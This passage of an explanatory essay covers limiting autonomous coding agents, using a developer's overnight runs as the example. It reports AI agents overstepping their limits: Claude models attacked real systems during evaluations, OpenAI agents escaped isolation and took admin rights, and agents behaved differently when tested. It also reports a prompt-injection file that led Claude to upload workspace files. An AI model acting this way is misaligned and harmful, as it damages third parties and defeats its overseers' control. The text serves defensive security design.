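Short answers can be as dangerous as long instructions. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That one-word reply determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation. An unattended agent should accept it only from someone with the authority to approve the release, and the system that releases the draft should check that authority.

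Even a working network limit can let data out. In Anthropic's Cowork, the agent's virtual machine could connect only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's workspace could exploit this access. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that enforced the limit allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

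Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the API only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. The company also now treats each approved domain as permission to use everything reachable there.

By that standard, Ben's list of one allowed domain is safe only because the company runs its own Git server. If the company used a public hosting service, the same list would let his agent push code to a stranger's repository, so the rule would have to restrict the account as well as the domain. Requiring an autonomy entitlement wouldn't prevent such an upload, because it takes only one request and could happen just as easily in an attended session.

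### An agent that exceeds its task

An agent can overstep without an attacker. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, and a subagent on one of the company's clusters deleted jobs that belonged to other people. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed larger incidents, all of which began in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Each evaluation gave a model a fictional target and hidden information to retrieve from it. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and the models attacked real systems while trying to solve the exercise.

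Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook the real internet for part of a simulation. It now attributes the models' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Researchers reran the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

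This is a good reason not to let an agent's account of its situation affect what it may do. Anthropic tested new offline monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated misled them too. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

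OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them. They reached the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At one point, agents exploited a more privileged internal service to obtain administrator rights that nobody had given them.

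The agents that overstepped were mostly stuck on their tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Ben could accidentally create the same conditions by asking his agent to pass a test that is itself wrong. He should tell it to stop and report when it can't finish. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

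OpenAI also had an early chance to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. It continued until the agents overloaded a shared service on 4 July. If an entitlement recorded what each run may access, responders could compare such activity with that record, but they would also need instructions to stop a run that went outside its limits.

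None of these agents had ordinary developer access. They worked in evaluation environments without the safeguards the companies put on released products, and they were instructed to attack something. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the two companies' disclosures, notes that Anthropic's evaluations ran on infrastructure separate from its internal systems. The incidents show the need for containment, but they don't test whether separating autonomy from developer access reduces harm, because no comparison group had the same access and less autonomy.

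The evidence for containment is fairly strong, but most of it comes from the companies themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's incident with Redwood Research and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI's environment was isolated, but the agents found a way through, so one barrier isn't enough to stop a capable model that keeps trying.

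The entitlement determines whether Ben's overnight job may run. Once the job starts, only the limits on it restrain an agent that oversteps. Such an agent can ruin the test branches if it runs in the container, but on Ben's laptop it could use the deployment script.

### Stolen credentials

Suppose an attacker copies Ben's ordinary browser session. They can't use it to start an unattended run, because the agent service requires a fresh sign-in with Ben's hardware key. That may not matter to the attacker, because the session already gives them access to the repository, where they can work by hand or with their own agent.

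A company's entitlements govern only the agents it runs. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials that allowed changes to the users' accounts. No rule Hugging Face set for its own developers' agents could have made OpenAI's agents ask for approval. Only the permissions on the stolen credentials, and how quickly somebody revoked the credentials, could limit their use.

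An attacker who steals the agent's delegated token gets only the rights that Ben, the agent and the task have in common. For the overnight job, that means access to the test branches until the token expires. A separate token also lets an administrator cut off a single agent. OpenAI had given many evaluation runs the same credential for a shared service, so cancelling it would have affected all of them.

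A copied token can also defeat a limit on the number of actions. Zhou and Zhang describe a task that permits one purchase, but two agents each have permission to buy one item, so they buy two without either exceeding its own limit. Similarly, if Ben's run has a cap of 2,000 actions and each session keeps its own count, a thief with a copy of the token can take another 2,000. To prevent this, the agent service has to keep one count for the whole run and reserve each action against the cap before it happens.

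Revoking a token stops later requests, but it doesn't recover data that has already left and may not stop a request that a service has already accepted. If a deletion timed out just before the token was revoked, responders have to check with the service that received the request to find out whether the deletion went through.

### The four cases compared

The table shows the effect of the autonomy entitlement by itself, without the container. It uses the earlier company of 400 developers, 40 of whom hold the entitlement.

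| Case | What the entitlement prevents | What it only reduces | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived user | Unattended runs started by people who don't hold it | The number of people who could start one for an attacker, from 400 to 40 | Anything a deceived user runs or approves in an ordinary session |
| Hostile text | Unattended reading of hostile text by non-holders' agents | The hours in which agents read such text with nobody watching | Attended sessions, saved instructions and uploads through approved domains |
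| Agent exceeds its task | Unattended overreach by non-holders' agents | The number and length of unattended runs | Overreach during a permitted run, or with a user's careless approval |
| Stolen credentials | Unattended runs started from an ordinary stolen session | The time for which a stolen run token works, if it expires quickly | Direct use of the credentials, by hand or with the attacker's own agent |

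The last column would be much the same if the company gave the entitlement to four people instead of 40.

### Limits that hold when the agent fails

To shrink that last column, an organisation has to limit what agents can reach, including agents in standard sessions.

Anthropic points out that nobody can extract a credential from a sandbox it never entered. An intermediary outside the agent's environment can hold the credentials and make the requests. In one design that Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and the intermediary checks the approval and carries out exactly that operation. A compromised agent can still request harmful operations that the rules allow, but it can't give the credential to someone else to use later.

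Outbound traffic should be off unless a task needs it. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also asks outside evaluators to permit only the connection to the model and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. This check matters because neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew that the machines had internet access, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Ben's container could test a connection to a harmless outside address at startup and launch the agent only if the connection fails. Any shared service inside the boundary that can reach the internet needs the same scrutiny.

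Production work needs its own account. If Ben's everyday account can't deploy, neither can an agent that borrows it, whether he is watching or not. To deploy, he signs in to a second account that no agent tool can use. If 100 developers each deploy five times a week and the switch takes two minutes, the company loses about 17 hours a week. That seems worthwhile for keeping production out of reach in all four cases, though an attacker can still go after the second account. Anthropic has also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to its model weights and customer data.

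Finally, an agent shouldn't have authority over its own permissions, so it shouldn't be able to edit its settings, its list of approved domains or the schedule that starts it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get this process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where no component had the authority to grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out because the product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, but the code the agent runs is still confined.

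Containment makes an agent harder to monitor. Security software on the user's computer can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards instead of watching live. A company that moves unattended runs into containers should have the containers send out their own logs. It should also build as little of the boundary as possible itself, because Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software held up across its products, while its own proxy let the files out.

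### The blast radius of two agents

Suppose Ben can run the same refactoring agent either with all his access rights or with restricted access, where it can change only one repository and has no production credentials. The invented figures below show the staff time needed to recover from the worst the agent could do in each case.

| | Developer's full rights | One repository, no production credentials |
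|---|---|---|
| Restoring repositories, at 3 hours each | 40 repositories: 120 hours | 1 repository: 3 hours |
| Restoring the production database and handling the outage | 400 hours | No access |
| Replacing exposed credentials, at 2 hours each | 25 credentials: 50 hours | 1 credential: 2 hours |
| **Total** | **570 hours** | **5 hours** |
| Data that could leak | 200,000 customer records and all the source code | The source code of one repository |

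The blast radius is 114 times larger with full rights, even before counting the customer records, which no amount of staff time can recall.

Now let the two agents differ in autonomy as well. The agent with full rights runs overnight in auto mode, with the earlier 14% chance of at least one harmful command. The restricted agent runs in bypass mode, with a 59% chance. If every harmful run caused the worst possible damage, the expected losses per night would be:

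$$0.14 \times 570 \approx 80 \text{ hours} \qquad\qquad 0.59 \times 5 \approx 3 \text{ hours}$$

The restricted agent is four times as likely to do something harmful, but its expected loss is about 27 times smaller. To match that loss, the classifier would have to reduce the other agent's risk to about 0.5% a night. Most harmful commands do much less than the worst possible damage, so both losses are upper limits. The ratio would change if typical damage were a different fraction of the worst case for each agent.

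The comparison also holds only if the restricted agent has no route to production. If it can edit the repository's build script and the build server holds production credentials, it can reach production. This route could exist even if a month of logs showed no misuse. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover the unauthorised effects an agent could still cause as well as what it has done. For Ben's container, a tester could use the agent's credentials to attempt a deployment, a merge and a read from another repository, and confirm that each fails.

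### Making authority depend on current evidence

An organisation grants an entitlement based on evidence, such as a successful pilot. That evidence can go out of date while the entitlement remains, as it did when Anthropic's incident-response agent got a new model. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever a change affects the evidence behind it.

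The proposal distinguishes two ways in which evidence can stop counting. A test report may be invalid because it has expired or someone has forged it. It may also be perfectly genuine but describe different circumstances. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

$$\text{Valid}(e, t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "this agent stays within its task". A policy then converts those claims into what the agent may do now, within a ceiling that the responsible person or organisation has set.

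Suppose Ben's employer has tested his agent for 200 hours in the containers, and then the vendor updates the model. The test report now applies only to the old model. Ben's entitlement still sets the agent's maximum level, but the policy could reduce the agent from Level 3 to Level 1 until the company has tested the new model. The agent can't raise its own authority by becoming more capable, because it controls neither the entitlement nor the policy.

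Each change in authority also produces a new version number, which Shajari calls an epoch. The system labels each action it approves with the current epoch. If Ben's agent queues a merge under epoch 7 and the agent's authority shrinks before the merge runs, the epoch becomes 8 and the enforcement point rejects the merge. The agent must then request approval again under the new rules.

Shajari tested the scheme on a prototype trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The prototype refused trades outside the declared limits and cut the agent's authority after someone replaced the model. When the market moved into conditions that the evaluation hadn't covered, the agent's maximum order fell from \$10,000 to \$1,000 and it lost permission to trade live. The original limit and live trading were restored when the market returned to normal. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy allowed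 orders of \$5,000 and kept live trading. Changing the dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect on the agent's authority. An order approved under an old epoch never reached the broker.

These results show that the prototype follows its own rules. Shajari designed both the system and the scenarios, and no one has independently validated it or compared it with other systems that re-check permissions continuously. The tests fed each change directly to the prototype, so they don't show whether it would detect a change in practice. They also didn't cover stolen credentials, forged evidence or an agent that bypasses the enforcement point. The scheme wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because nothing about the agent had changed.

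The quality of the evidence is a deeper problem. Shajari acknowledges that an agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, and that Shajari's model doesn't account for this. Anthropic, studying its own incidents, simulated the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems. A policy that restored an agent's authority based on such a test might be relying on behaviour that appears only in tests.

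A company can adopt the most useful part without building the rest by recording the model and tool versions for which it approved each elevated entitlement, and suspending the entitlement when either changes. This would be a nuisance if the vendor released updates every week, so the company would also need a short standard test that lets it approve most updates the same day.

### When standard access is already too broad

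In many companies, an ordinary developer can read every repository and deploy to production. An attended agent can then do nearly everything an unattended one can, so controlling autonomy separately may seem pointless.

How much the separation helps depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose the company's developers run 1,000 attended sessions a week like Ana's, with 60 commands each, and 40 overnight runs like Ben's in bypass mode. At the earlier rate of one harmful command in 2,000, about 30 of the attended sessions and 24 of the overnight runs will include at least one. If users catch 13.6% of the harmful commands, as the testers did, a harmful command will still run in about 26 attended sessions. Requiring containers for the overnight runs would then keep the agent away from production in 24 of the 50 harmful sessions. If the attended sessions use auto mode, and it blocks 89% of harmful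 commands as it did in the same study, only about three of those sessions will be harmful, and the overnight runs will account for 24 of the remaining 27.

So the objection is strongest where people approve commands by hand, and weaker where a good classifier reviews the attended work. In both cases, it is right that removing production access from everyday accounts matters more than adding a separate entitlement. Removing that access would protect production in every session, and in the phishing and theft cases too. An entitlement that let 40 people run agents overnight with their full rights would mostly limit how many people could cause a disaster.

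Separation is still worthwhile while access is too broad, because the company can attach conditions to the permission to run agents unattended. Removing production rights from 400 developers could take months, since each team will have scripts that depend on those rights. Requiring 40 people to use a container without production credentials could take a few weeks, and it covers the runs when nobody is there to notice a mistake. Managers may then treat removing the developers' production rights as less urgent. Before anyone gets permission to run an agent unattended, the company should remove everyday accounts' access to anything it couldn't restore or recall, such as customer data.
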